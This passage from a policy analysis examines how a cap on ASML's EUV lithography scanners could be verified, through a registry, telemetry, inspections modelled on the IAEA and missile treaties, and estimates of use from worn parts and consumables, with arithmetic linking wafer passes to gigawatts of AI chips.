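ASML and the holder should each report these details separately, so that neither could hide a scanner without the other's help. Customs records and export licences would provide a further check, because shipping a scanner's 40 containers generates a lot of paperwork.

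The parties could also check the whole registry with simple bookkeeping:

$$N_{\text{end}} = N_{\text{start}} + B - D$$

The number of scanners on the list at the end of a period would have to equal the number at the start, plus those ASML completed in that time, minus those inspectors saw destroyed. If ASML completed 40 scanners in six months and inspectors saw two destroyed, the list would have to grow by exactly 38. Sales between chipmakers, moves, upgrades and retirements would change the entries but not the total. Spare sets of optics would need a similar account, with Zeiss reporting how many it had made.

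The first list would be the hardest to get right, and the equation would carry any error in it into every later count. Inspectors would have to visit at least 314 operating scanners, find those in transit or storage, and find out what happened to each of the 26 retired ones. Chipmakers would probably resist publishing the results, since the number and type of a company's scanners reveal a good deal about its production plans. The inspectors and member governments could keep the full entries confidential and publish only each country's totals.

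## Verifying declared scanners through servicing, remote data and inspection

A registry entry can go out of date after an inspector signs it, because the holder may move the scanner, run it harder or take it apart. Inspectors cannot visit every machine every week, so they would need ongoing information between visits. ASML already collects some of this information because it installs the scanners, repairs them and receives data from them.

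### What ASML knows about a working scanner

The ASML presentation that gave the count of 314 machines also describes their telemetry, the operating data they send out. According to Tom's Hardware, EUV scanners communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems. The data probably include what an engineer needs to diagnose a fault remotely, such as error codes, light source power and the number of wafers exposed. It is not public which readings leave the fab or whether the customer can filter them first.

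ASML's staff also see the machines. According to Techzine, the company argues that EUV scanners need ongoing maintenance by its employees. A fab with a dozen scanners would therefore rarely be without ASML engineers, who would notice a missing scanner. They would probably also be involved in any move, since the presentation states that customers cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall a scanner without ASML's direct help.

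| Source of information | What is on record | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | ASML can detect interruptions and unusual behaviour | ASML can count each scanner's wafer passes |
| Engineers | ASML employees maintain the machines | Large fabs have ASML engineers on site almost all the time |
| Spare parts | The machines need a lot of maintenance | ASML can match each order to a particular scanner |
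| Software | ASML's software controls all its scanners | A scanner needs a licence that ASML could refuse to renew |
| Moves | Customers need ASML's help | Nobody else has learned to do the work |

Almost everything in the middle column comes from ASML, so it shows what the company says it can do. Export licence records are partly independent of ASML. In October 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that it was extending licensing to services and specific spare parts for less advanced chipmaking equipment. It assesses each application by the goods, their stated use and the end user, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site. Similar records for EUV parts would let inspectors compare ASML's service records with what the company told the licensing authority. How quickly a scanner uses up parts also helps indicate how much it prints.

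ASML probably knows more about where scanners are than about how customers use them. "All the tools we have shipped, we know where they are," Fouquet said in a May 2026 interview carried by AIChief. According to *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, he also said that every machine is either in use with a customer that ASML monitors or has been dismantled and returned to the company. If that is true of all 26 retired scanners, inspectors could look for them at ASML instead of searching customers' warehouses.

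Fouquet also described an internal barrier between employees who may work with EUV technology and those who may not. ASML's staff in China may not, so anyone running a diverted scanner there would need to find engineers elsewhere, perhaps among former ASML employees.

### Remote shutdown and the loss of service

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML could remotely disable EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded. According to TNW (2024), US officials had worried that China might obtain TSMC's scanners, and ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut them down. The Register found it unclear how a kill switch would work. ASML declined to discuss one with The Register but confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

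Bangkok Post's version of the Bloomberg story links the shutdown to regular servicing and updates, and TNW says ASML could deliver it in a software update. An army that seized a fab could block that method by refusing updates. A command sent over the data link would work faster, but only if nobody had cut the link.

A licence that expired unless ASML renewed it would be more dependable, because the scanner would stop even if its holder cut off all contact. There is no public evidence that EUV scanners work this way. Chipmakers would have good reason to object, since a clerical error or a cyberattack could halt a fab. Whoever controlled the renewals could also stop most of the world's leading-edge production, so an agreement that used expiring licences would probably have to require several parties to approve any refusal to renew.

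ASML could also stop servicing a scanner. Evertiq writes that the machines need many technicians and would stop working without them, but does not say how soon. The collector mirror typically lasts well over a year, so a lack of replacement mirrors alone would not stop a scanner quickly, though other parts may fail sooner. A holder who expected to lose service could stockpile spares or strip some scanners to keep others running.

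How much a scanner can still produce after ASML withdraws depends on how quickly its output declines. Suppose a scanner normally prints enough layers for 59,000 wafers a year, and its output falls steadily to zero after ASML withdraws. If the decline takes six months, the scanner still processes about 15,000 wafers. If it takes two years, it processes 59,000. ASML's repair history would give negotiators a better estimate of the rate of decline, particularly cases where a part or an engineer arrived late.

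### The dispute of June 2026

ASML's ability to track its scanners came under public scrutiny in June 2026. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, first reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

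US officials also made a broader allegation, telling Bloomberg anonymously they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV scanners, including systems for transporting them. They declined to share the evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof that a scanner was in China.

ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China". In the same statement, reported by Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, the company also denied shipping any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". ASML circulated its presentation in Washington and argued that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine unnoticed or run it without the company's knowledge.

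The Dutch government said little in public. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that listed equipment, components and technology need a licence, and that it enforces the rules strictly. A member of parliament then asked whether the United States had shared any evidence. Sjoerdsma (2026), the minister for foreign trade, replied on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities act when they have reason to, that they had none at the time, and that the government would not publicly discuss its exchanges with other countries. He agreed that unproven allegations should not influence Dutch export controls. An internal note from a week earlier, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), calls the reports "geruchten", or rumours.

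There are good reasons to doubt that a complete scanner reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea because of the machine's size and its need for installation and calibration. The United States had also aired such suspicions before without producing evidence. *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China*, from TNW, argues that ASML depends on its export licence, so risking it to supply one Chinese customer would be close to corporate suicide. This argument makes a deliberate sale by ASML's management unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against diversion by a customer, a middleman or an employee.

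Both sides had interests at stake. ASML had its reputation and licence to protect. The US government was pressing the Netherlands to tighten export controls, and lawmakers had introduced a bill in April that would further restrict ASML's business in China.

ASML's statement also covers only what ASML shipped, and a scanner or part could have reached China through somebody else. Equipment for transporting a scanner is arguably not "used in" one, so the statement may not cover it, although Gore-Langton reports that ASML also denied exporting EUV-related equipment. Fouquet's claim that no EUV machine is in China is broader, but it depends on the same company records.

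ASML's records thus gave the public a strong argument but no independent proof. Gore-Langton, following Bloomberg, describes the company as left to prove a negative. This is easier for complete scanners, because inspectors can account for each one. If ASML has delivered 340 scanners and inspectors find that every one is either outside China or destroyed, then none is in China. Most are probably in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so Washington and its partners could check them if the chipmakers let them in. They would also have to confirm the total from ASML's production records and Zeiss's optics records.

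Inspecting the scanners would not settle the allegation about parts, which would have to be accounted for separately. It also would not show whether someone had built an EUV machine in China.

The dispute was harder to resolve because the American evidence was secret, and ASML could not answer a claim about a particular site or serial number without seeing it. An agreement could let an accuser give such details to inspectors in confidence, and the inspectors would check them and publish only the result. Nuclear inspection already works partly this way. Baker finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) identifies suspected secret facilities mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and suggests that the IAEA's own investigations make the findings more credible to other countries.

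### An inspection system, step by step

The system would start with a baseline declaration, in which ASML and every holder would list the scanners they knew of on the same date, without seeing each other's lists. Inspectors would investigate any differences. Even a dishonest declaration would be useful, because it would force a cheat to give details that others can check. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for radiation shielding in hospitals, although the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

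In the first inspection, inspectors would visit every scanner, read its serial numbers and watch it expose a test wafer, so that a holder could not pass off an empty frame as a working machine. They would also compare the building with its floor plan and look for unlisted scanners. A team that checked four machines a day would need about 80 working days to check 314, not counting travel. The visits would not have to be simultaneous, because reinstalling a scanner takes months and a holder could not show it to inspectors in one fab and have it running in another the next week.

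Inspectors would then attach tags, which identify a machine, and seals, which show whether anyone has opened it. A plain serial number is fairly easy to copy, so the IAEA's seals include features that are harder to counterfeit. Engineers open scanners often, so seals would suit only parts that routine service doesn't touch, such as the projection optics and the frame. If an engineer had to break a seal, ASML and the holder would both report it, and an inspector would fit a new one. Inspectors might also be able to identify a scanner by its optics, because each set has its own slight imaging errors, which they could compare with factory measurements. The errors change somewhat with age, so the match would be approximate.

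Between visits, each scanner would send data to a neutral inspectorate. To check compliance with a capacity cap, the inspectorate would need only the number of wafer passes per scanner per day, normally about 3,200. A sealed counter inside the machine could record this number and sign each message with a secret key, so the inspectorate could detect any later change. Detailed logs would stay at the fab, and inspectors could read the logs for a few randomly chosen days during a visit.

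Accurate counters would matter more than finding the occasional missing machine, because if every holder under-reported its passes by 5 per cent, the hidden output would equal that of about 16 scanners.

A holder who wanted to move a scanner would give notice, perhaps 60 days ahead, and ASML would file its own notice of the planned work. Inspectors would seal the scanner's 40 containers, check them on arrival and watch the scanner print again. Cameras at the fab's loading doors would help detect an unannounced move without filming the production floor.

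Inspectors would check all these records through spot visits at short notice. The IAEA's minimum of 24 hours seems adequate for checking that a scanner is present, because nobody could bring back a removed scanner and rebuild it in a day. To let inspectors check use, the fab would have to submit its daily totals before it knew that a visit was coming. The IAEA uses a similar method, called a mailbox declaration, for deliveries of nuclear material.

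The number of visits depends on the number of sites. Suppose the scanners are at 30 sites and inspectors choose one at random each time, so they may choose a site they have just visited.

| Visits a year | Chance that a given site gets at least one visit that year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29% |
| 28 | 61% |
| 68 | 90% |

The alternative is a rota, which would cover all 30 sites in 30 visits, but after each visit the fab's operator would know that it would not be inspected again until the next round. A mixture of the two would probably work best. The IAEA sets the interval between its regular inspections according to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For scanners, the equivalent is the time needed to move one and get it printing again. Since that takes months, confirming each machine's presence every three months, in person or by camera, should usually be enough.

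Such a system would be cheap compared with the machines. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, less than the price of one new EUV scanner.

When a holder scrapped a scanner, inspectors would check its identity, watch the dismantling and account for the optics before the inspectorate closed the registry entry.

### Comparison with missile treaties

The INF Treaty, START I and New START, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union or later Russia, used much the same methods to limit nuclear missiles. Each side told the other where it kept its missiles and any bombers the treaty covered, and when it destroyed any of them. Inspectors then checked the lists, mostly by counting and measuring. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

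| Missile treaties, as Baker describes them | Equivalent for scanners |
|---|---|
| Regular exchange of data on every missile's location | Registry, with separate reports from ASML and the holder |
| Serial numbers on missiles | Serial numbers and seals on the optics and frame |
| 10 to 28 inspections a year | Probably more, if every fab is to face a high chance of a visit |
| Sharing of flight-test data | Daily totals of wafer passes |
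| Permanent monitors at the exits of missile plants | Permanent monitors at ASML's Dutch assembly plant |

Permanent monitoring might work better for scanners than it did for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union posted 30 people at a time to live beside certain missile assembly plants and examine anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. One company assembles all new EUV scanners in the Netherlands, so a single team there could check every scanner legally added to the world's stock.

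Scanners are harder to verify in other ways. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers but cannot see into a fab. The superpowers could also check a declaration with their own intelligence and respond with their own forces. A small country that joined a scanner agreement would have to rely much more on the inspectorate.

Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which is encouraging, though he counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat. An earlier IAEA system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, most notably in Iraq. Tags and telemetry on declared scanners would have the same weakness, so an agreement would also need ways to find undeclared machines.

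### Objections to relying on servicing and data

Chipmakers would worry about their secrets. A competitor might work out from even a daily count of wafer passes how quickly a new process was growing, and could learn much more from detailed logs. The inspectorate could delay the release of daily figures and give member governments only quarterly national totals. Chipmakers evidently accept some disclosure, since ASML, which supplies all the big ones, already receives data from their machines. Foreign inspectors are harder to accept, but fabs could insist on the rules used under START I, which let hosts escort inspectors, control their travel and check their equipment.

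Inspections would burden some countries more than others, however. If China has no EUV scanners, it could join without opening any EUV fabs to inspectors, while Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to admit inspectors, some of whom might be Chinese. The Soviet Union refused inspections during the first missile talks because it feared spying, and the countries with scanners might refuse for the same reason. They would at least want China to open its advanced fabs to inspection in return.

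A holder could also fake the data. The crudest method is to record a normal month and replay the recording while running the scanner harder or taking it apart. The inspectorate could defeat this by sending an unpredictable number that the sealed counter had to include in its next signed message, since an old recording would not contain it. A more capable cheat would feed the counter false signals. To guard against this, the counter would need its own sensor in the same sealed unit, such as one that detects EUV light near the wafer. Inspectors could test the sensor by running a known number of wafers. These measures are plausible but would need development, and ASML would have to show that an extra sensor did not disturb a machine that positions wafers to within nanometres.

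Governments can defeat telemetry more simply by ordering a fab to cut the link. Others would notice the outage but could not be sure it was deliberate, because networks also fail for innocent reasons. The agreement could allow each site a small number of outages. Similarly, START I banned encryption and other ways of hiding flight-test data but permitted 11 exceptions a year. After a longer outage, the inspectorate could assume that the scanner had run at full speed the whole time. At 160 wafers an hour, it would deduct about 115,000 passes from the holder's allowance for a 30-day outage, compared with about 97,000 for a machine working 84 per cent of the time. The holder would then gain nothing under the cap by hiding the scanner's use. The penalty would not deter a government that had decided to leave the agreement, but the other governments could still treat the outage as a warning.

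ASML's own interests are a further problem, because it earns money from selling and servicing scanners and its customers would want as many passes as they could get. If ASML and a chipmaker both profited from extra output, they could agree on a false figure, and comparing their reports would not expose it. ASML (2025) has said that suppliers cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. The same division of work would suit a cap. ASML would supply records and technical help, while the inspectorate would control the counters, choose the sites to visit and decide whether a holder had complied.

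Withdrawing service is the most awkward sanction because it would also weaken verification. Governments already use servicing as a means of pressure. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to stop companies servicing sensitive chipmaking equipment in China, and the bill that US lawmakers introduced in 2026 would ban some of this work. If ASML withdrew from a fab that had broken the cap, the scanners would start to wear out, but its engineers would no longer see them and the remote data might stop. The holder would also have less reason to admit inspectors, since the penalty would already have been imposed.

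An agreement could reduce this problem by keeping the inspectorate's counters, cameras and visits separate from ASML's service contracts, so that they could continue after ASML left. It could also apply the sanction in stages, stopping upgrades first, then non-urgent parts, and withdrawing engineers last. The threat would work best while the holder still received parts and had to keep supplying data to get the next delivery. ASML's contracts would have to permit this staged withdrawal. Officiële Bekendmakingen records that Dutch members of parliament have asked whether a servicing ban could lead to claims for breach of contract.

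## Estimating use from consumables and worn parts

A sealed counter inside each scanner would measure its use most directly, but a determined holder might tamper with it. Inspectors could independently check the declared number of wafer passes against the machine's wear and its consumption of delivered materials, since both increase with every pass. Some items wear with each pulse of EUV light, some with each hour the machine is on, and some with each wafer.

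### The collector mirror

Tin from the plasma builds up on the collector mirror, which gradually reflects less light. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) explains that hydrogen protects the mirror only partially, because the gas also absorbs EUV light and its pressure has to stay low. Tin can also drip onto the mirror from the walls of the source vessel. Once the mirror reflects too little light, engineers swap the whole collector module and clean the removed one outside the machine, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020).

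ASML measures this wear per billion pulses, and the rate has fallen quickly:

| Scanner or date | EUV power (watts) | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 | 0.15% | 28 hours |
| ASML update, 2021 | 250 | 0.05% | not given |

The first three rows come from *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), which also gives a collector lifetime of more than 100 billion pulses. The last row comes from *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* (Chen), a summary of a conference talk. It gives a 10 per cent drop after 200 billion pulses, or 46 days of non-stop firing. There appears to be no public figure for the NXE:3800E.

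Zeiss supplies the optics for EUV scanners, but it is less clear who cleans used collectors. Laser Focus World's *Optics for scanning* describes the collector as the most expensive consumable in the light source and says it takes a very long time to make. A scanner's holder would therefore struggle to stockpile collectors secretly at short notice.

### Tin, droplet generators and laser parts

The droplet generator melts tin and pushes it through a filter and a vibrating nozzle. It comes with the source, which ASML's Cymer subsidiary makes. EUV Litho, a company that runs a yearly workshop on EUV sources, reported that the generator's lifetime had risen from 80 hours in 2013 to 1,500 in 2019, and expected it to reach 4,000 a year later. Fomenkov's talk at the same workshop gave an average of just over 700 hours in the field, so the 1,500 hours may apply only to the newest design. A scanner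 that runs 84 per cent of the year would need about ten generators a year if each lasted 700 hours, but only two if each lasted 4,000.

By Fomenkov's figures, a source fires 50,000 tin droplets a second, each 27 micrometres across. That uses about 13 grams of tin an hour, or 110 kilograms in a year of continuous running. Tin use is a poor measure of wafer passes, because droplets probably keep flowing while the scanner changes wafers or waits for work. Tin is also an ordinary industrial metal, so a fab could easily buy an extra 100 kilograms.

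TRUMPF supplies the drive laser, which uses a chain of four amplifiers. The laser's parts probably age mainly with running time. ASML's reliability tests also suggest this. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel et al., 2023) reports thousands of hours of trial running on the NXE:3800E's laser and droplet generator. Inspectors could use laser parts to estimate running hours, but they would need TRUMPF's repair records to know how long each part normally lasts.

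### Photoresist, masks and pellicles

Photoresist use tracks the number of wafer passes more closely than use of anything else on the list, because the fab has to coat a wafer before every exposure. If each coating took 1 millilitre, a scanner performing 1.2 million passes a year would need 1,200 litres. The main suppliers are a few mostly Japanese chemical companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, so inspectors could compare a fab's purchases with their sales records. Photoresist also has a limited shelf life, which makes it harder to stockpile than metal parts.

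Masks are much less useful for estimating use. A fab needs a new set for each chip design, but it can print a thousand wafers or a million with the same set. Purchases of mask blanks, the coated plates that mask shops make into masks, therefore follow the number of designs. The main suppliers of blanks are Hoya and AGC, both Japanese. Mask cleaning is more closely related to use, since particles land on masks during exposure. In 2019 Fomenkov put the rate at about one particle per 10,000 wafers, which would be about 120 a year for a scanner making 1.2 million passes. But fabs can clean masks in-house, and the particle rate depends on how clean the scanner is.

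A pellicle is a thin film stretched over the mask to keep particles off its surface. Heat and radiation gradually damage the film. The pellicles in Fomenkov's tests survived at least 10,000 wafers at 250 watts, so a scanner that used pellicles on every pass might need up to 120 a year. Mitsui Chemicals, the main supplier, announced in April 2026 that it was aiming for at least 10,000 wafers at 1,000 watts. Another Japanese company, LINTEC, reports a more durable coating for its pellicles in *Latest Developments in CNT Pellicle Technology for EUV Lithography* (2026).

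However, fabs do not use pellicles on every layer. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that they were in production use on select layers. Mitsui's new plant has a planned capacity of 5,000 pellicles a year, according to Mary Bailey's *Mitsui Chemicals to set up mass-production facilities for CNT pellicles*. If each lasted 10,000 wafers, a year's output would cover 50 million passes, about 13 per cent of what 314 scanners could perform at 1.2 million passes each. Other pellicles are also on sale, but estimating a fab's total passes from its pellicle purchases would still be unwise.

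### Hydrogen and electricity

*Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023) reports that an EUV scanner uses about 600 standard litres of hydrogen a minute, most of it in the light source. That comes to roughly 28 tonnes a year, which industrial gas companies deliver, in some places by trailer every day. Bailey, who works for the vacuum equipment maker Edwards, describes EUV's gas use as steady and continuous, and says in Atlas Copco's *Closing the loop in chip manufacturing* (2026) that EUV "operates in steady state". Hydrogen use therefore probably follows the hours the light source is on, whether or not the scanner is printing.

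Recycling further weakens the link between hydrogen deliveries and scanner use. Edwards now sells a system that recovers about 80 per cent of the hydrogen. A fab that installed it could double its scanners' running hours and still buy 60 per cent less hydrogen than before. According to imec's *Edwards' new hydrogen recovery system reduces costs, risks and environmental impact*, existing scanners use more hydrogen after performance upgrades, so consumption can also rise for innocent reasons.

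It is hard to estimate a scanner's use from its electricity consumption without knowing how much power it draws while idle. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E, measured in 2025, down from 5.9 the year before, but this is an average for a working machine and does not show idle power. If idling took 70 per cent of full power, a scanner that went from working half the time to working all the time would use only 18 per cent more electricity. If idling took 20 per cent, the increase would be 67 per cent.

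The consultancy TechInsights puts a Low-NA scanner's demand at up to 1,170 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city*. TechInsights' annual figure of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours, quoted in Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter*, is that power multiplied by the hours in a year, so it is a maximum and doesn't indicate typical use. EUV accounts for only about 10 per cent of a fab's electricity, so inspectors would need a meter on each scanner. Minute-by-minute readings would be more useful than the yearly total because they might show when the laser was firing.

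### From worn parts to wafer passes

An inspector can convert worn collectors into wafer passes with a simple formula:

$$W = \frac{n \cdot T}{q}$$

W is the number of wafer passes, n is the number of collectors replaced, T is the number of pulses each collector lasts, and q is the number of pulses needed per wafer.

A "pulse" here means one flash of EUV light from one droplet. The laser hits each droplet twice in current sources and would hit it three times in ASML's planned 1,000-watt source, which heise reports would use 300,000 laser pulses a second. The same number of flashes would therefore give a different laser pulse count depending on the type of source.

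At 160 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 22.5 seconds. A source firing 50,000 times a second without a break would use 1.13 million pulses per wafer. The true number, q, is lower because the source does not need to make light while the scanner moves to a new wafer. If the source fires for between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, q lies between 0.68 million and 1.13 million, or about 0.9 million give or take 25 per cent.

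Suppose a fab has ten scanners that could together perform about 12 million passes a year. A cap limits the fab to 6 million, and it declares 6 million. Inspectors find that it replaced nine collectors during the year.

Published collector lifetimes vary too widely to show whether the declaration is true. Using Chen's 200 billion pulses for T gives 2 million passes. But a collector may still be usable after losing 10 per cent of its reflectivity, and Bits&Chips has reported that collectors typically last well over a year. A fully used scanner fires about 1.1 trillion pulses a year, so T could be 1.2 trillion, which gives 12 million passes. The inspectors would need ASML's repair records for the exact collector model.

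Suppose those records support 1.2 trillion pulses, with an error of 25 per cent. Timing adds an error of about 11 per cent for ten scanners, because some collectors were already partly worn when the year began and others were still in use when it ended. If the three errors are independent, the inspectors can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives 37 per cent. Their estimate is 12 million passes, plus or minus 4.4 million. If 4.4 million is the standard error, the true number should lie between 7.6 and 16.4 million about two times in three. The declared 6 million falls outside this range, but an honest fab could occasionally produce such a result.

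Now suppose photoresist records point to 11 million passes, with a standard error of 2.8 million. The inspectors can average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The standard error of the result is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4.4^2} + \frac{1}{2.8^2}}} \approx 2.4$$

The combined estimate is 11.3 million passes, plus or minus 2.4 million. The fab's declaration is now 2.2 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.4 when the inspectors used only the collectors. That would justify a thorough investigation.

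Using two estimates together works only if their errors are independent. Collector wear and photoresist use have little in common, so they make a good pair. Collector wear and droplet generator wear would make a worse pair because both depend on how the fab runs the source.

The method also needs a large enough group of scanners. A single scanner would go through 0.9 collectors a year at full use and 0.45 at half use, so inspectors might well count one replacement in either case. To tell the difference, they would need several years of records, or permission to measure how much reflectivity the installed collector had lost. Even for a large fab, the error of about 20 per cent is far too big for inspectors to detect a holder under-reporting its passes by 5 per cent.

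### Evasion and innocent variation

A holder who expected a cap could stockpile spare collectors, then replace them twice as often without any rise in deliveries. Inspectors should therefore count replacements, using serial numbers and seals, and ask to see each worn part. Counting newly made collectors would be even more misleading than counting deliveries if cleaned collectors go back into service. ASML reused 90 per cent of all parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2025. If the same share applied to collectors, nine replacements would require only about one new collector.

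ASML's records might also miss some replacements of other parts. TSMC's patent *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that chipmakers may do some of this work themselves.

Leaving collectors in place for longer is probably the best way to cheat. According to a reply in Chen's forum thread, a fab can compensate for a dim collector by moving the wafer more slowly, which lowers throughput. Suppose a fab normally replaces a collector after it has lost 20 per cent of its reflectivity, and now waits until it has lost 40 per cent. Each collector lasts twice as many pulses. The average light level falls from 90 to 80 per cent of the original, so each wafer needs more pulses, but the fab still gets 78 per cent more wafers from each collector. Inspectors could counter this by measuring each collector's reflectivity when the fab removes it and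 adding up the losses.

Changes in the exposure dose, the amount of light the photoresist needs, can mislead inspectors even when nobody is cheating. Fomenkov's figures for leading test resists between 2013 and 2019 range from 21 to 58 millijoules per square centimetre. A fab that raised its dose from 30 to 45 would wear out its collectors as if it had made 50 per cent more passes. A fab that was cheating could blame excess wear on a higher dose, so inspectors should check the claim against the type of photoresist the fab buys.

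New parts cause the opposite error. If ASML doubled the life of the collector, a fab could double its output without replacing collectors more often, and inspectors using the old figure would miss the increase. Better parts can also reduce the number of pulses per wafer. Maas and colleagues found that a more reflective collector raised an NXE:3600D from 160 to 185 wafers an hour. The NXE:3800E has a source of more than 500 watts with an improved droplet generator, laser and collector, according to Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024), so all its conversion figures may differ from those of older models. Sources in development will change them again. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* describes one with 100,000 droplets a second.

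A fab can also stop using pellicles, which would make that indicator useless and affect the collector estimate. Light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a pellicle that transmits 90 per cent each time lets through 81 per cent overall. Removing it would cut the pulses per wafer by about 19 per cent. The fab would risk printing more defects, but it might accept this on chips that can tolerate a few.

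Test wafers mainly affect estimates based on photoresist. A capacity cap counts every wafer pass, so a fab would have to declare its test exposures and could not use them to explain extra passes. But engineers also coat wafers they never expose, flush photoresist through the pipes and throw away old stock. A cheating fab could exaggerate this waste to hide extra passes. It could also halve the photoresist used on each wafer, if the process allowed it, and completely hide a doubling of passes. Inspectors would have to measure the photoresist used per wafer during unannounced visits.

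### Which items would show a doubling

A scanner can double its output only if it has been working at half its capacity or less, which has been common. Maas and colleagues count only 51 scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, although ASML had shipped 181 of the relevant models by the end of that year (some of them too late to run for long). Raising the speed would not usually be enough, since even the move from the NXE:3600D to the NXE:3800E adds only 44 per cent, from 160 wafers an hour to 230, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. An operator who cheated would mostly have to run the scanner for longer.

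The table shows what should happen if a scanner goes from working half the time to all the time, with the same parts and processes. The result depends on whether the fab previously switched the source off between jobs or left it running.

| Item | Increase if the source was off when idle | Increase if it was left running |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 100% | 100% |
| Collector wear | 100% | about 100% |
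| Pellicles, on layers that use them | 100% | 100% |
| Droplet generators and tin | about 100% | close to zero |
| Drive-laser parts | about 100% | probably small |
| Hydrogen, without recycling | about 100% | close to zero |
| Electricity, metered at the scanner | up to 100% | 18%, if idling takes 70% of full power |
| Masks and mask blanks | none | none |

Photoresist use and collector wear are the best indicators if inspectors can check the amount of photoresist per wafer and the reflectivity of old collectors. Pellicle use could provide supporting evidence at a fab that uses pellicles consistently. Droplet generators, laser parts, hydrogen and electricity would reveal a doubling of scanner use only if the fab had previously switched off its EUV sources when the scanners were idle. A holder planning to cheat could leave the sources running from the start, which would cause some extra wear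 and raise its electricity bill.

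## How much output a fixed number of scanners allows

A scanner's yearly output depends on how many hours it is ready to work and how many wafers it exposes in each of those hours. For a group of scanners,

$$W = N \cdot 8{,}760 \cdot a \cdot r$$

W is the number of wafer passes in a year, N is the number of scanners, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The availability, a, is the share of those hours in which a scanner is ready to work. The achieved throughput, r, is the average number of passes a scanner makes per available hour. If a scanner is ready but has no wafers to expose, the lost time lowers r but not a.

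A delivery cap limits only N. Chipmakers can still raise a and r, and get more chips out of each pass, without buying another machine.

### From wafer passes to gigawatts of AI chips

Patel used this arithmetic in March 2026 to estimate how many AI chips the world's scanners could support. He measures the chips by the power capacity, in gigawatts, of the data centres they would fill. By his figures, one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI processors, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

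The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in all. Patel estimates a total of roughly 2 million passes for all wafers, which implies about five for each of the others. Nearly half of the passes are therefore for chips other than the main processor, probably mostly memory. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that DRAM could eventually need up to ten EUV exposures per wafer. That would raise the total for a gigawatt to about 2.8 million passes.

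Patel assumes 75 passes an hour and 90 per cent availability, so one scanner makes

$$8{,}760 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 75 \approx 591{,}000$$

passes a year. Dividing 2 million by this number gives 3.4 scanners, and he rounds it to three and a half. This is about half the output per scanner assumed in earlier sections, where 1.2 million passes a year came from running an older model at its rated speed.

At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the 314 scanners in operation could supply about 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. They also print processors and memory for phones, computers and other products. Patel expects about 700 scanners by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they printed only AI chips. He compares this with the 52 gigawatts a year that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants by then, which would take about 180 scanners, or a quarter of the fleet.

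His forecast of the fleet now looks slightly low. He assumed that ASML would build a little over 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade, but ASML has since begun looking into a capacity of about 110 for 2028. If it reached that rate and held it, the fleet would number about 760 scanners at the end of 2030, without subtracting retirements, and could supply nearly 220 gigawatts a year.

### Why 75 wafers an hour when the rating is 220

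The NXE:3800E had a rated throughput of 220 wafers an hour until ASML raised it to 230 in 2026. Patel uses a third of that without explaining why, but there are several good reasons to use a figure well below the rating.

The rating describes a favourable test. Maas and colleagues give the conditions: 96 full-size exposures on each wafer, a clean collector mirror, and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose makes a large difference. ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and 135 at a dose of 30. In other words, a wafer takes 21.2 seconds at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher one. If exposure time rises in proportion to the dose, the time per wafer in seconds is roughly

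$$t = 10.2 + 0.55 \cdot D$$

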